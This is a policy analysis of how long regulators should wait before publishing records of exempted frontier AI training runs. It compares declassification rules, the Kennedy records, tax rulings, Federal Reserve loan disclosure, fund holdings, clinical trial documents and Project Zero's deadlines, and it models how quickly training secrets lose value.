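Britain has twice shortened the time it keeps government records closed. The Public Records Act 1958 opened most records after 50 years, and an amendment in 1967 reduced this to 30. In 2009 a review led by Paul Dacre, then editor of the *Daily Mail*, recommended 15 years. The government settled on 20, and Parliament passed the change in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. To spread out the transfers, departments sent two years' worth of records to the National Archives each year from 2013, reaching the 20-year limit after a decade.

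Britain's 20-year deadline is mainly for handing records to the archives. Since 2005, people have been able to request records of any age under the Freedom of Information Act, so 20 years is the maximum wait for records that are not sensitive. A department needs a minister's approval to keep a record longer, and an advisory council of outsiders examines the request. The intelligence agencies have blanket permission to keep most of their records.

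The rule failed for records that the archives did not know about. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it was holding about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies in a secure building at Hanslope Park, many of them long past the date for transfer. It did so only because elderly Kenyans were suing the government over torture in the 1950s. In 2013 the government agreed to pay £19.9 million to 5,228 claimants. No fixed period, whether 20 years or 30, would have opened files that the Foreign Office had left off its lists. A public notice of each training exemption would guard against this, because outsiders would know that a record existed and when to expect it.

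### The Kennedy assassination records

In 1992, the US Congress passed the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act, which took decisions about releasing the government's files on the assassination largely away from the agencies that held them. The official inquiry had found that Lee Harvey Oswald, acting alone, shot Kennedy in Dallas in November 1963. Many Americans doubted this, and Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* revived demands for the files.

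The Act required agencies to find their records on the assassination and send them to the National Archives, with a presumption of immediate disclosure. Agencies could ask to postpone the release of particular passages, but an independent Assassination Records Review Board of five people from outside the government decided whether they had shown clear and convincing evidence of harm. Only the president could overrule the board on the agencies' own records. The board closed in 1998. The Act set a final deadline of 26 October 2017, 25 years after its passage, for releasing whatever remained secret. The president could extend this deadline only by certifying that release would cause an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations that was grave enough to outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

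Presidents extended the deadline five times:

| Date | President | What happened | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | Trump | The archives released 2,891 records. Trump let agencies withhold others while they reviewed them again. | 26 April 2018 |
| 26 April 2018 | Trump | The archives released 19,045 documents, many still with redactions. | 26 October 2021 |
| 22 October 2021 | Biden | Biden cited the pandemic's effect on the review. About 1,500 documents followed in December. | 15 December 2022 |
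| 15 December 2022 | Biden | The archives released 13,173 documents. Biden gave agencies more time for a smaller set. | 30 June 2023 |
| 30 June 2023 | Biden | Biden issued what he called his final certification. | No single date |

The agencies had 25 years' notice of the 2017 deadline but still asked for more time when it came. In 2023 Biden replaced the deadline with "transparency plans", which tied the release of particular passages to events such as a person's death. By then the public could see more than 99 per cent of the records, but several thousand documents still had redactions.

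On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered officials to prepare a plan for the full release of records on John F. Kennedy's assassination. The FBI then searched its holdings and found about 2,400 records it had never identified as part of the collection. The National Archives began publishing on 18 March and released about 77,000 pages within three days. Many of the documents were already public with passages blacked out. The release contained new details of CIA operations, but historians who read the documents found nothing that overturned the official conclusion about Oswald. Trump's order did not by itself open records under court seal or those containing tax information, which other laws protect.

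In July 2025 the CIA also released files on George Joannides, an officer who in 1963 had managed a group of Cuban exiles that had dealings with Oswald. When a committee of Congress investigated the assassination in 1978, the CIA made Joannides its contact with the committee without telling it about his earlier role.

The Act opened most of the collection by the end of the 1990s, thanks in large part to the review board. The final deadline, which was supposed to work without a board, was less effective. After the board closed, the agencies had to persuade only the president, who relied on them to explain how much the secrets mattered. The records themselves may explain part of the difference, since the passages still withheld in 2017 were the ones the agencies had defended hardest. Even so, an automatic deadline seems to need an independent body that still exists when the deadline arrives.

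### Why release dates slip

The agency that wrote a secret document usually knows the most about it and has the most to lose if the public reads it. Under the executive order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But outsiders cannot easily check their reasons while the document is secret, and an official who releases something harmful risks far more than one who withholds something harmless. The appeals panel also consists of officials from agencies that have secrets. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2009 that the panel had become somewhat more independent because Obama's order removed a veto over its decisions that the intelligence agencies had held since 2003.

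An outside board changes this balance without releasing everything. The Civil Rights Cold Case Records Review Board, which examines government files on unsolved racist crimes, reported one example in its *Notice of Formal Determination on Records Release* (2026). Agencies had requested 2,089 postponements, some concerning secret grand jury evidence, in 14,469 pages of records. The board approved 1,726 of the requests in full and 35 in part, and refused 328. But it still ordered the full release of 12,884 pages, or 89 per cent.

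The volume of classified material causes a different kind of delay. Reviewers have to read each page before deciding whether it is safe to release, and agencies create secrets faster than people can review them by hand. In fiscal 2016, agencies reported 55.2 million decisions to copy or reuse classified information in new material. This number is not directly comparable to the 43.9 million pages they declassified that year, because a single decision may produce an email or a long report. Referral multiplies the work when several agencies have to read the same page.

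Exceptions become normal when renewing them is easier than ending them. The Kennedy postponements are an example, though each extension covered fewer passages than the last. Across the government, agencies withheld more than half of the pages they reviewed in 2015 and 2016, whereas the National Declassification Center had released 82 per cent of the first 51 million pages it fully processed. The center handles records already in the archives' custody, which may be less sensitive, but its results show that release can be the usual outcome when a specialist body manages the process.

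Political attention also affects which records the public gets to see. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, asked for priority release of 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings for the president. These records come from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission had wanted the public to see them, but they remain classified more than two decades later.

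### The case for review before release

Defenders of these delays argue that reviewers do find dangerous material, and that nobody can take it back once it is published. There is good evidence for the first claim. In 1998 Congress, worried that agencies had accidentally declassified nuclear weapons information in the rush of the mid-1990s, ordered the Department of Energy to check. By 2006 the department had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn about 6,600, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Most of the withdrawn pages concerned the past numbers and locations of weapons, but some contained design information.

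That is about one page in 30,000, and the search cost about $22 million. For the narrow category of information on how to build a bomb, finding one page probably justifies a lot of wasted reading, though a critic could call the search a poor use of money.

In 2006, ISOO audited more than 25,000 records that agencies had quietly removed from the archives' open shelves. In its sample, 64 per cent met the standard for classification, so their original release had been a mistake. Another 24 per cent clearly did not meet it, and the rest were doubtful. Such removals now seem rare, and the National Archives' *FY 2025 Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* lists none for the last three months of 2024.

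The Kennedy release of March 2025 also showed the risk of hurrying, because it exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, including former congressional staff who were still alive. The government had held these records for decades, and a competent review would have caught the numbers. Former officials raised a more serious version of the same worry in July 2026, after Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* that one of them warned that careless releases could ruin tools for computer spying, damage relations with other countries and get people killed.

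These cases justify a review before the deadline, but not an extension when the review runs late, since the 25-year rule and the Kennedy Act both gave agencies decades to prepare. An agency that finds a bomb design or the name of a living informant can black out that passage and release the rest.

### Lessons for exempted training runs

A regulator could fix the publication date when it grants an exemption, before anyone knows whether the run will go well or badly. Officials would then have less reason to choose a long delay to protect themselves. Publication should go ahead on that date without a further decision. The referral rule is a useful model because an agency that does not answer in time can no longer object. Under the online version of the MIRI treaty, by contrast, a training run can go ahead if the agency does not respond.

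The volume of records should be a much smaller problem than it is for government archives, because a moratorium would presumably allow few large runs. A small staff could prepare each record for publication during the run, marking sensitive passages as they were added. The logs of a large run might be enormous, but the application, the decision and the main monitoring results would fill far fewer pages than a government archive.

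Few training details are likely to stay sensitive long enough to justify decades of secrecy. Such long periods make sense for the identity of an informant, who may be in danger for life, and for a bomb design from the 1950s, which can still help somebody build a bomb. Even the ten-year default would be too slow for checking an exemption, because under a "hardwired pause" of ten years, a record from the first year would appear only as the pause was ending.

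The executive order makes a narrow exception for weapons designs and does not extend the classification period for the rest of the file. A regulator could likewise spend longer withholding only the technical details that would help someone evade the rules, and publish the rest on time.

Event-based dates would need more care. If disclosure were due at the end of the training run, a developer could delay it by continuing to make small changes to the model and claiming that the run was still going. Inspectors would have to be able to confirm the event themselves, and the schedule would need a latest possible date in case the event never came.

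## Disclosure delays of weeks to years in tax, finance, medicine and software security

A 25-year delay may suit an informant's name, but many regulators handle information that stays sensitive for much less time. A company's merger plan is sensitive until the deal closes, and a flaw in a web browser is sensitive until users have installed the fix. The delays for such information range from a few weeks to several years. The rules for American tax rulings and no-action letters are the closest parallels to a training exemption, because both deal with official answers that a single firm relies on.

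### Tax rulings

A company planning an unusual transaction can ask the U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how tax law will apply to it. The answer, called a private letter ruling, can save the company a lot of money, and competitors would like to know who has received one. Congress made these rulings public in 1976, and the current rules are in *Internal Revenue Code § 6110*.

When the IRS issues a ruling, it must mail the taxpayer a notice that it intends to publish the text, and it publishes the text 75 to 90 days after the mailing. A taxpayer who has already tried the IRS's own procedures has 60 days from the mailing to ask the Tax Court for more deletions. Filing suit postpones publication until the court decides.

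A taxpayer that has not yet completed its transaction can ask the IRS to delay publication by up to 90 more days. If the transaction is still incomplete after that and the taxpayer shows good cause, the IRS can add up to 180 days. The extension ends 15 days after the IRS determines that the transaction is complete. A notice mailed on 2 March 2026 would normally be published between 16 and 31 May. With both extensions, the latest date would be 25 February 2027, just under a year after the mailing.

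Before publication, the IRS deletes trade secrets and anything that identifies the taxpayer. It instructs its staff to replace specific dates with symbols if the dates could identify the taxpayer. After publication, anyone can request the background file, which includes the taxpayer's application and its correspondence with the IRS, with similar deletions.

Anonymity would make favouritism hard to detect, so Congress added a safeguard. If an outsider, such as a politician, contacts the IRS about a pending ruling, the published text must give the date of the contact and the kind of person who made it. Anybody then has 36 months from publication to ask a court to reveal the taxpayer's name. The court must do so if one could reasonably conclude from the evidence that "an impropriety occurred or undue influence was exercised" by or on behalf of the taxpayer.

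This safeguard applies only when a third party has contacted the IRS, so pressure from the taxpayer's own lawyers does not allow a lawsuit. Anonymity would probably achieve little for training exemptions, because only a few firms can train a frontier model, compared with the thousands of taxpayers among whom the IRS can hide a company, and a description of the run might be enough to identify the firm. The three-year period for lawsuits is more useful because it gives outsiders time to study a decision after they see it.

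### No-action letters

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. A firm unsure whether its plan is legal can describe it to the SEC's staff and ask them to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action. A favourable reply is called a no-action letter. The SEC's rule on publishing these letters also covers requests for some exemptions from securities law. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the rule's text as in force in June 2026, under the title *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*.

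The SEC must normally publish the request and the reply as soon as practicable after it replies. A firm can ask for confidentiality when it applies, but it has to give reasons, and the staff can grant no more than 120 days from the date of the reply. The rule does not provide for an extension. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, has the same limit for its letters.

If SEC staff think they should deny a firm's request for confidentiality, they tell the firm before answering its main question. The firm then has 30 days to withdraw its letter. If it does, it gets no reply, and the letter stays in the SEC's files unpublished. A firm therefore cannot get permission first and argue about publication later.

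An AI regulator could likewise settle the publication date before granting an exemption, so that a developer that disliked the date could withdraw before training anything. This would avoid the problem with patent applications, whose owners can withdraw after the office has done much of its work. But the SEC rule also keeps withdrawn requests secret, so outsiders looking for favouritism could not compare them with successful requests.

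The SEC's 120 days would also last longer than many training runs. If a developer started promptly and finished in 23 days, a record published on the last permitted day would appear about three months after the run ended.

### Borrowers from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lends through its discount window to banks that run short of cash. Even if a bank is sound, depositors who hear that it borrowed there may fear it is failing and withdraw their money. The Office of Senator Warner's *Bill Summary* (2026), which accompanies a bill to encourage use of the window, describes banks as extremely reluctant to borrow for this reason.

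The Federal Reserve used to keep its borrowers' names secret. Bloomberg and Fox News sued for its lending records from the 2007–2009 financial crisis and won, and the Fed released them on 31 March 2011. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set fixed delays for disclosing later loans.

The Federal Reserve must now publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral for each discount window loan. It does so on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter in which it made the loan. Details of loans made between 1 January and 31 March 2023 were therefore due to be published on 31 March 2025, 24 to 27 months later.

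Temporary emergency programmes have a separate schedule. The Federal Reserve publishes the borrowers' names one year after it formally ends a programme. To stop it from postponing disclosure by never ending a programme that has stopped lending, the law treats a programme as ended 24 months after its lending stops. Names can still stay secret for a long time, since those of the first borrowers are also withheld during the lending period.

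The law gives nobody the power to extend either delay, but the chairman may publish sooner if that would serve the public interest without harming the lending. Under the Kennedy records law, by contrast, the president could postpone the final deadline.

The bank failures of March 2023 tested both schedules. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve created an emergency lending programme over a weekend. Bloomberg News' *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023) reported that the central bank would publish the programme's total lending every Thursday but withhold the borrowers' names until a year after it ended. The programme made its last loans in March 2024. Huther's *Takeaways from the data release of borrowing from the Fed* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Federal Reserve released details of all 9,812 transactions.

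Discount window lending reached a record after the collapse, which could have suggested to observers that many banks were weak. The borrowers' names, released two years later, showed that a few banks had borrowed most of the money. The ABA Banking Journal, a magazine of the bankers' trade association, reported that First Republic Bank did most of the borrowing in spring 2023. Huther found that three failed banks and their successors received more than 80 per cent of the money lent between 13 and 31 March but took out only 3 per cent of the loans. Many of the other loans were probably tests, since banks often borrow less than $10,000 overnight to check that their access works.

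A regulator that published only the number of exempted runs, or their combined FLOP, could mislead people in the same way. One very large run might account for nearly all of the computation, and the public would not know whose it was.

Totals can also reveal too much. The Federal Reserve publishes a weekly balance sheet for each of its twelve regional banks, so a sudden jump in one region may point to a large local bank. The Warner bill would require the Federal Reserve to consider changing these reports so that they don't put individual banks at a disadvantage. The bill summary lists no change to the two-year delay. A U.S. House bill in the previous Congress would have shortened the delay to four quarters, but it did not become law.

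Late publication also reveals small official errors. On 14 December 2022 the Federal Reserve charged six borrowers half a percentage point too much. It disclosed this in its *Discount Window Announcements* on 31 December 2024, the day it published the loans. The borrowers could have noticed the mistake themselves, but the public had to wait two years to learn of it.

It is less clear whether two years is long enough to protect a bank. Kleymenova (2013), in a preliminary draft of *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, studied the release that courts forced in 2011. Over four days, shares in banks that had used the window gained about 1.1 per cent relative to those of similar banks that had not. Investors therefore still learned something new from the names after about two years, and the news was apparently good. Yet the borrowers then held more cash and similar assets and took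 fewer risks, which Kleymenova interprets as an effort to avoid needing the window again.

These banks had borrowed believing that their names would stay secret. Banks that know the publication date in advance might behave differently, perhaps by avoiding the discount window from the start. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General had to review the new confidentiality rule, and its report, *No Changes Recommended to Freedom of Information Act Exemption* (2013), advised keeping the rule because earlier release could harm banks and markets. But the review covered information requests only up to October 2012, about a month after the first scheduled release, so there was very little experience to judge.

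### Fund holdings

Investment managers in the United States who manage at least $100 million in listed shares and similar securities must publicly report these holdings every quarter on the SEC's Form 13F. The report is due within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The delay gives managers some time to finish buying or selling before other investors copy their trades or get ahead of them.

A manager can ask for a longer delay, but must explain for each holding how publication would reveal its strategy and damage its competitive position. While the SEC considers the request, the manager leaves those holdings out of its public report. The SEC usually grants confidentiality for up to a year and can extend it. If the SEC denies the request, the manager must publish the missing holdings within six business days.

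*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on what managers hide. It searched reports from 1999 to 2007 for later amendments that added holdings missing from the original. Of the 3,134 institutions in the final sample, 232 had used confidential filings. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often trade on their own research, made up about 30 per cent of the institutions but 56 per cent of the confidential filings. When a hedge fund asked for secrecy, it hid about a third of its portfolio by value on average.

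The hidden shares were more often in companies involved in mergers or similar events, and in smaller companies that few analysts followed. Private research is likely to be worth most in these cases. Funds also took almost three times as long to build their hidden positions as their published ones.

The hidden holdings also beat the same funds' published holdings by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points a year over twelve months, after adjustment for risk. This suggests that managers mostly asked to hide information that still had value after 45 days, though some may also have wanted to hide risky shares. The difference doesn't measure how much the secrecy itself earned them, because they chose to hide the holdings they expected to perform best.

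When the SEC refused a request and forced publication within 180 days, the share price rose by about 1 per cent on average. It did not rise significantly when funds published voluntarily after a similar wait. A fund still buying the shares would have had to pay the higher price.

A serious weakness of the procedure was that a fund could gain months of secrecy just by asking. The SEC refused 17.4 per cent of the confidential filings in the initial sample, but a refusal usually took between two and twelve months. Agarwal and colleagues found that the holdings in refused requests stayed hidden for about as long as those in other requests.

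In August 2007, the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw filed a blank form and asked the SEC to keep its whole portfolio confidential. The SEC refused on 19 October, and ten days later the firm published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. The failed request had delayed disclosure by 76 days, and the SEC had rejected similar requests from the firm before. To prevent such delays, an AI regulator could decide on any extension before the original publication date and publish on time if it has not decided by then.

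Unmarked omissions can mislead as well. In August 1997 the public report of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, left out its well-known 8 per cent stake in Wells Fargo, which it had reported confidentially to the SEC. Investors evidently thought Buffett had sold, and the bank's shares fell 5.8 per cent in an hour. The SEC tightened its conditions for confidentiality the following year. A public record of a training run should therefore show where the regulator has removed something, even if the removed information must stay secret.

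### Clinical trial documents

The European Union tried much longer delays for medical trial records, then abandoned them. Since January 2022, companies and universities have used a single online system, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), to apply to test medicines on people in the EU. The law makes most trial information public but protects personal data and commercial secrets.

Under the original rules, a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, could defer publishing important documents, including the protocol, or detailed plan of the trial. Sponsors could wait up to seven years after the end of the trial for the earliest tests in humans, and up to five years for the larger trials that follow. A large trial may itself last several years, so a patient who joined one at the start might have waited most of a decade to read its full protocol.

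In October 2023, the EMA's board adopted rules that abolished deferrals of disclosure requested by sponsors. The rules applied from 18 June 2024. The agency wanted to give patients and doctors information about trials earlier and to reduce the work for sponsors and regulators, who had found the system complicated.

The EMA now publishes trial documents sooner, but it publishes fewer of them. For example, it no longer publishes the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor summarizes what is known about the medicine for the doctors running the trial. Sponsors can still black out personal data and commercial secrets in the documents that are published.

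An AI regulator could similarly remove the most sensitive technical details permanently and publish everything else early, but experts would then be unable to examine those details even once they were harmless. Early publication is also easier for drug companies to accept than it would be for an AI developer, because patents can protect a medicine after its trial records appear.

### Software flaws

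Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014, searches for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately to the company or project that maintains the software. The maintainer then has 90 days to release a fix. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details, even though attackers can read them too.

A vendor that fixes the flaw within 90 days gets a further 30 days before the details are published, so that users can install the update. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 more days, which come out of those 30. The details therefore stay secret for about 120 days at most. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline for a fix is seven days instead of 90.

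Vendors usually meet the deadline. Google found that they had fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws its team reported under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018. The deadline probably contributed to this improvement, but vendors were also improving their own procedures, so the figures don't isolate its effect.

The threat of publication works on software vendors because they can make publication harmless by fixing the flaw first. The holder of a training exemption usually has nothing comparable to fix. A false application can't be made true after the run is over, so a publication date can only deter abuse in advance or expose it later.

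In July 2025 Project Zero began testing earlier announcements of flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day period ends, but still withholds the technical details. The team wanted to help companies that build other people's software into their own products. These companies often install a fix long after the original vendor releases it, and advance notice lets them ask the vendor about it and prepare.

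The risk is that attackers will learn which product to search. Project Zero accepts this because a product's name is little help in finding one flaw in a large program, which may contain millions of lines of code. It also recognised that some vendors would dislike the extra attention. The trial gives notice first and details later, and a regulator might do the same for training runs. However, rivals might learn more about an AI developer's business plans from its name and the ground for its exemption than attackers learn about a flaw from a product's name.

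### How the delays compare

| Case | What is withheld | Delay | Starting event | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rulings | The ruling and its file; names stay hidden afterwards | 75 to 90 days | IRS mails its notice | Up to 270 days while the transaction is incomplete |
| No-action letters | The request and the reply | None, or up to 120 days on request | SEC sends its reply | None |
| Discount window loans | Borrower, amount, interest rate and collateral | Eight quarters | End of the quarter of the loan | None |
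| Federal Reserve emergency programmes | The same details | One year | Formal end of the programme, at most 24 months after lending stops | None |
| Fund holdings | Shares and similar securities | 45 days | End of the quarter | Usually up to a year, renewable |
| EU trial documents, until June 2024 | Protocol and other documents | Up to five or seven years, at the sponsor's request | End of the trial | Abolished with the deferrals |
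| Project Zero | Technical details of the flaw | 90 days | Report to the vendor | Up to about 30 days |

The event that starts the delay matters as much as the length of the delay. A sponsor had some control over when its trial ended. The Federal Reserve decides when to end its own emergency programmes, which is why Congress needed the 24-month backstop. The end of a calendar quarter, by contrast, is a fixed date. For an exempted run, the date the exemption was granted would be nearly as simple to establish, because the regulator has to record it anyway.

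Most of these delays have a firm upper limit, whereas agencies have renewed secrecy orders on inventions for decades. The limits may be firm partly because the secrets mostly belong to private firms. The IRS has little to lose when a company's merger plan becomes public, so it has little reason to withhold it. An agency that classifies its own documents has more to lose from releasing them. A training exemption would involve both kinds of secret, the developer's technical methods and the regulator's decision to allow the run. The regulator might therefore enforce a deadline readily when only the developer objected, but much less readily when disclosure would reveal a mistake by its own officials.

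## How quickly training details lose commercial and security value

Some details of an exempted training run could be useful to a competitor for a few months, while others could be useful to a thief for as long as the model exists. A single disclosure delay for the whole record would therefore keep some details secret for too long or release others too soon. No known study measures how quickly these details lose their value. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns how fast AI developers catch up with one another.

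### What each part of the record gives away

A competitor who learns that a company has permission to train a large model can guess at its plans and perhaps apply for a similar exemption. Hackers learn which company to attack. Both advantages are probably small, because only a few companies can train such a model and they are already obvious targets. A competitor learns more from the stated purpose. If the permit is for a model that reads X-rays, the competitor can see which market the company means to enter, but the plan stops being a secret when the company starts selling the model.

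The compute figures would include the total FLOP, the number of chips and the length of the run. Competitors could use them to estimate the company's costs. If they also knew how well the model performed, they could tell whether the company had found a more efficient way to train. For example, if a model trained on 2e24 FLOP matched one trained on 1e25, they would learn that a fivefold reduction in compute is possible, though not how to achieve it. Outsiders often have to guess these figures today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, labels its estimate of 6.6e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for the later GPT-5.5.

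The methods and data are the most commercially valuable part of a training run's record. They include the code, the model's internal design, the mixture of training data and the many settings found by trial and error. The record of a large run would also show which of these choices worked at full scale, which is hard to learn otherwise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author of the MIRI draft, notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. A competitor that read the record could avoid some of those failures.

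Test results lose most of their commercial value when the model goes on sale, because companies usually advertise their scores. Safety results can stay sensitive for longer. A report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would help anyone with access to the model do the same until the developer fixed the weakness.

Information about where the weights are stored and how they are protected is of little use to an honest competitor but very useful to a thief. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a thief could run the finished model on only a few.

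### The half-life formula

The half-life of a secret is the time in which its value falls by half. If a secret is worth V0 at the start and its half-life is h, its value after a time t is:

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a training method is worth 100 when the run ends and has a half-life of four months. After three months, t/h is 0.75 and the method is worth about 59. After six months, t/h is 1.5 and the value is about 35. After eighteen months, the delay that patent offices use, t/h is 4.5 and only about 4 is left. The result depends heavily on the half-life:

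| Half-life | Value after 3 months | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59 | 35 | 4 |
| 12 months | 84 | 71 | 35 |
| 40 months | 95 | 90 | 73 |

Under the formula, a secret loses the same share of its value every month. But a real secret may keep nearly all its value until a rival publishes the same idea, and then lose it suddenly. The formula therefore works better as an average over many secrets than as a forecast for one.

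An average half-life for the whole record would also be misleading. Suppose that, of an initial value of 100, 80 lies in details with a half-life of four months and 20 in details with a half-life of forty months. After eighteen months, the first group is worth about 3.5 and the second about 14.6, so details that held a fifth of the original value now hold about four-fifths of what remains. If the regulator could identify these slow-fading details, it could hold them back and publish the rest with little loss to the developer.

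### How fast developers catch up

Anyone can download the weights of an open AI model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. The time open models take to match closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a leading developer's advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025 it had found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023.

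For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the simulations Epoch runs to reflect uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and developers of closed models do not always release their strongest ones.

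Among all models, the lead changes hands faster than that. In the scores that Epoch published with its estimate, a new model overtook the leader six times between November 2025 and April 2026. GPT-5 had led for 103 days before the first of these changes, while GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each led for only two weeks. The six completed leads lasted a median of about five weeks. Some of these changes may be noise, because the scores of the two short-lived leaders differed by less than one point and each has a margin of error of several points.

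Developers describe similar gaps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the race as close. Scher and colleagues, arguing for a ban in 2025, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

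These gaps are mostly measured from a model's release, but the methods behind the model are older. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by doing so. A rival that matched Mythos four months after its release would have matched methods at least eight months old. A disclosure delay that starts at the end of the training run would have to allow for the time a developer spends testing a model before selling it.

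A four-month lag also differs from a four-month half-life. If a company's only competitor caught up after four months, the company would have lost its whole lead, not half of it. With many competitors at different distances behind, the advantage fades more gradually. The example uses a four-month half-life for convenience, and the lag makes that value plausible but does not establish it.

A more serious difficulty is that a rival can match a model's performance without learning how its developer trained it. The rival may have used more chips, found a different method, or used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, mentions distillation and talent as possible ways for open and Chinese developers to compete with the frontier. In all these cases, the leader's method may still be secret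 and of some value to the rival. Distillation would be harder under a moratorium if the holder of an exemption did not offer its model to the public.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are better evidence about methods. According to *The Closing Window*, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A developer using year-old methods would need 3 to 60 times as much computation as one using the latest. The efficiency of old methods relative to the best available therefore halves every 7.6 months at the slow end of the range and every two months at the fast end. A half-life of four months corresponds to an eightfold improvement a year, which is well inside the range.

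These figures average over thousands of small improvements, and a single idea can stay valuable for much longer. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, still underlies most language models. If Google had kept it secret, it would have been valuable for far more than a few months.

Training details may also be losing value faster than before. The Associated Press reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help. If other developers have sped up as much, their current methods will go out of date sooner than older figures suggest.

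### What companies keep secret

What companies choose to publish also indicates which details they value. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information that they might publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the list of companies and the scoring criteria also changed. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it used 6e23 FLOP for its main model but gave no such figure in 2025, though it remained one of the three most open companies overall.

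Developers can publish a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points. People can download and run their models without learning what data the companies used. This is further evidence that training methods can stay secret after a developer has lost its lead in performance.

Not every developer needs secrecy to compete commercially. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency. They also suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to rank high. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, and a company with a larger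 technical lead might lose more by disclosing as much.

Arguments against disclosure usually concern business and security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) lists claims that too much transparency would harm innovation, expose trade secrets and personal data, or endanger computer systems and national security. Companies have acted on some of these concerns. Anthropic moved its research into restricted computing clusters to protect algorithmic secrets, and Tech Trenches reports that the company's prospectus said it delayed a training run because of the risk of weight theft.

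Developers may also fear lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and a published list of training data could help other authors sue. The pace of AI research doesn't affect how long this fear lasts. Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for a regulator to withhold information, and a law on exemptions could rule it out, just as American classification rules prohibit classifying information to prevent official embarrassment.

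### Why secrets might last longer under a moratorium

Training secrets lose value this quickly today because thousands of researchers, with growing numbers of chips, keep finding better methods and training better models. A moratorium would ban the large runs and might also ban much of the research. The best method known when the ban began could then remain the best for years. If so, a regulator that based its disclosure delay on 2026 figures would publish secrets while they still had nearly all their original value.

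Scher informally guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the guess speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. If progress fell in the same proportion, a half-life of four months would become 40 months at the upper end of his range and 400 months, about 33 years, at the lower end.

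Progress might not fall that far. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, so a few people with enough chips might achieve a lot. He points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Engineers who lost their jobs because of the ban would remember many of them. If governments set up "scientific preserves" where researchers published what they did, methods would also keep going out of date, though probably more slowly than now.

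A moratorium would lower a secret's initial value to honest competitors, but not by enough to offset its longer half-life. Suppose the moratorium cuts a method's initial commercial value from 100 to 20 and stretches its half-life from 4 months to 40. After 18 months, the method is still worth about 14.6, more than three times the 4.4 it would be worth without the moratorium.

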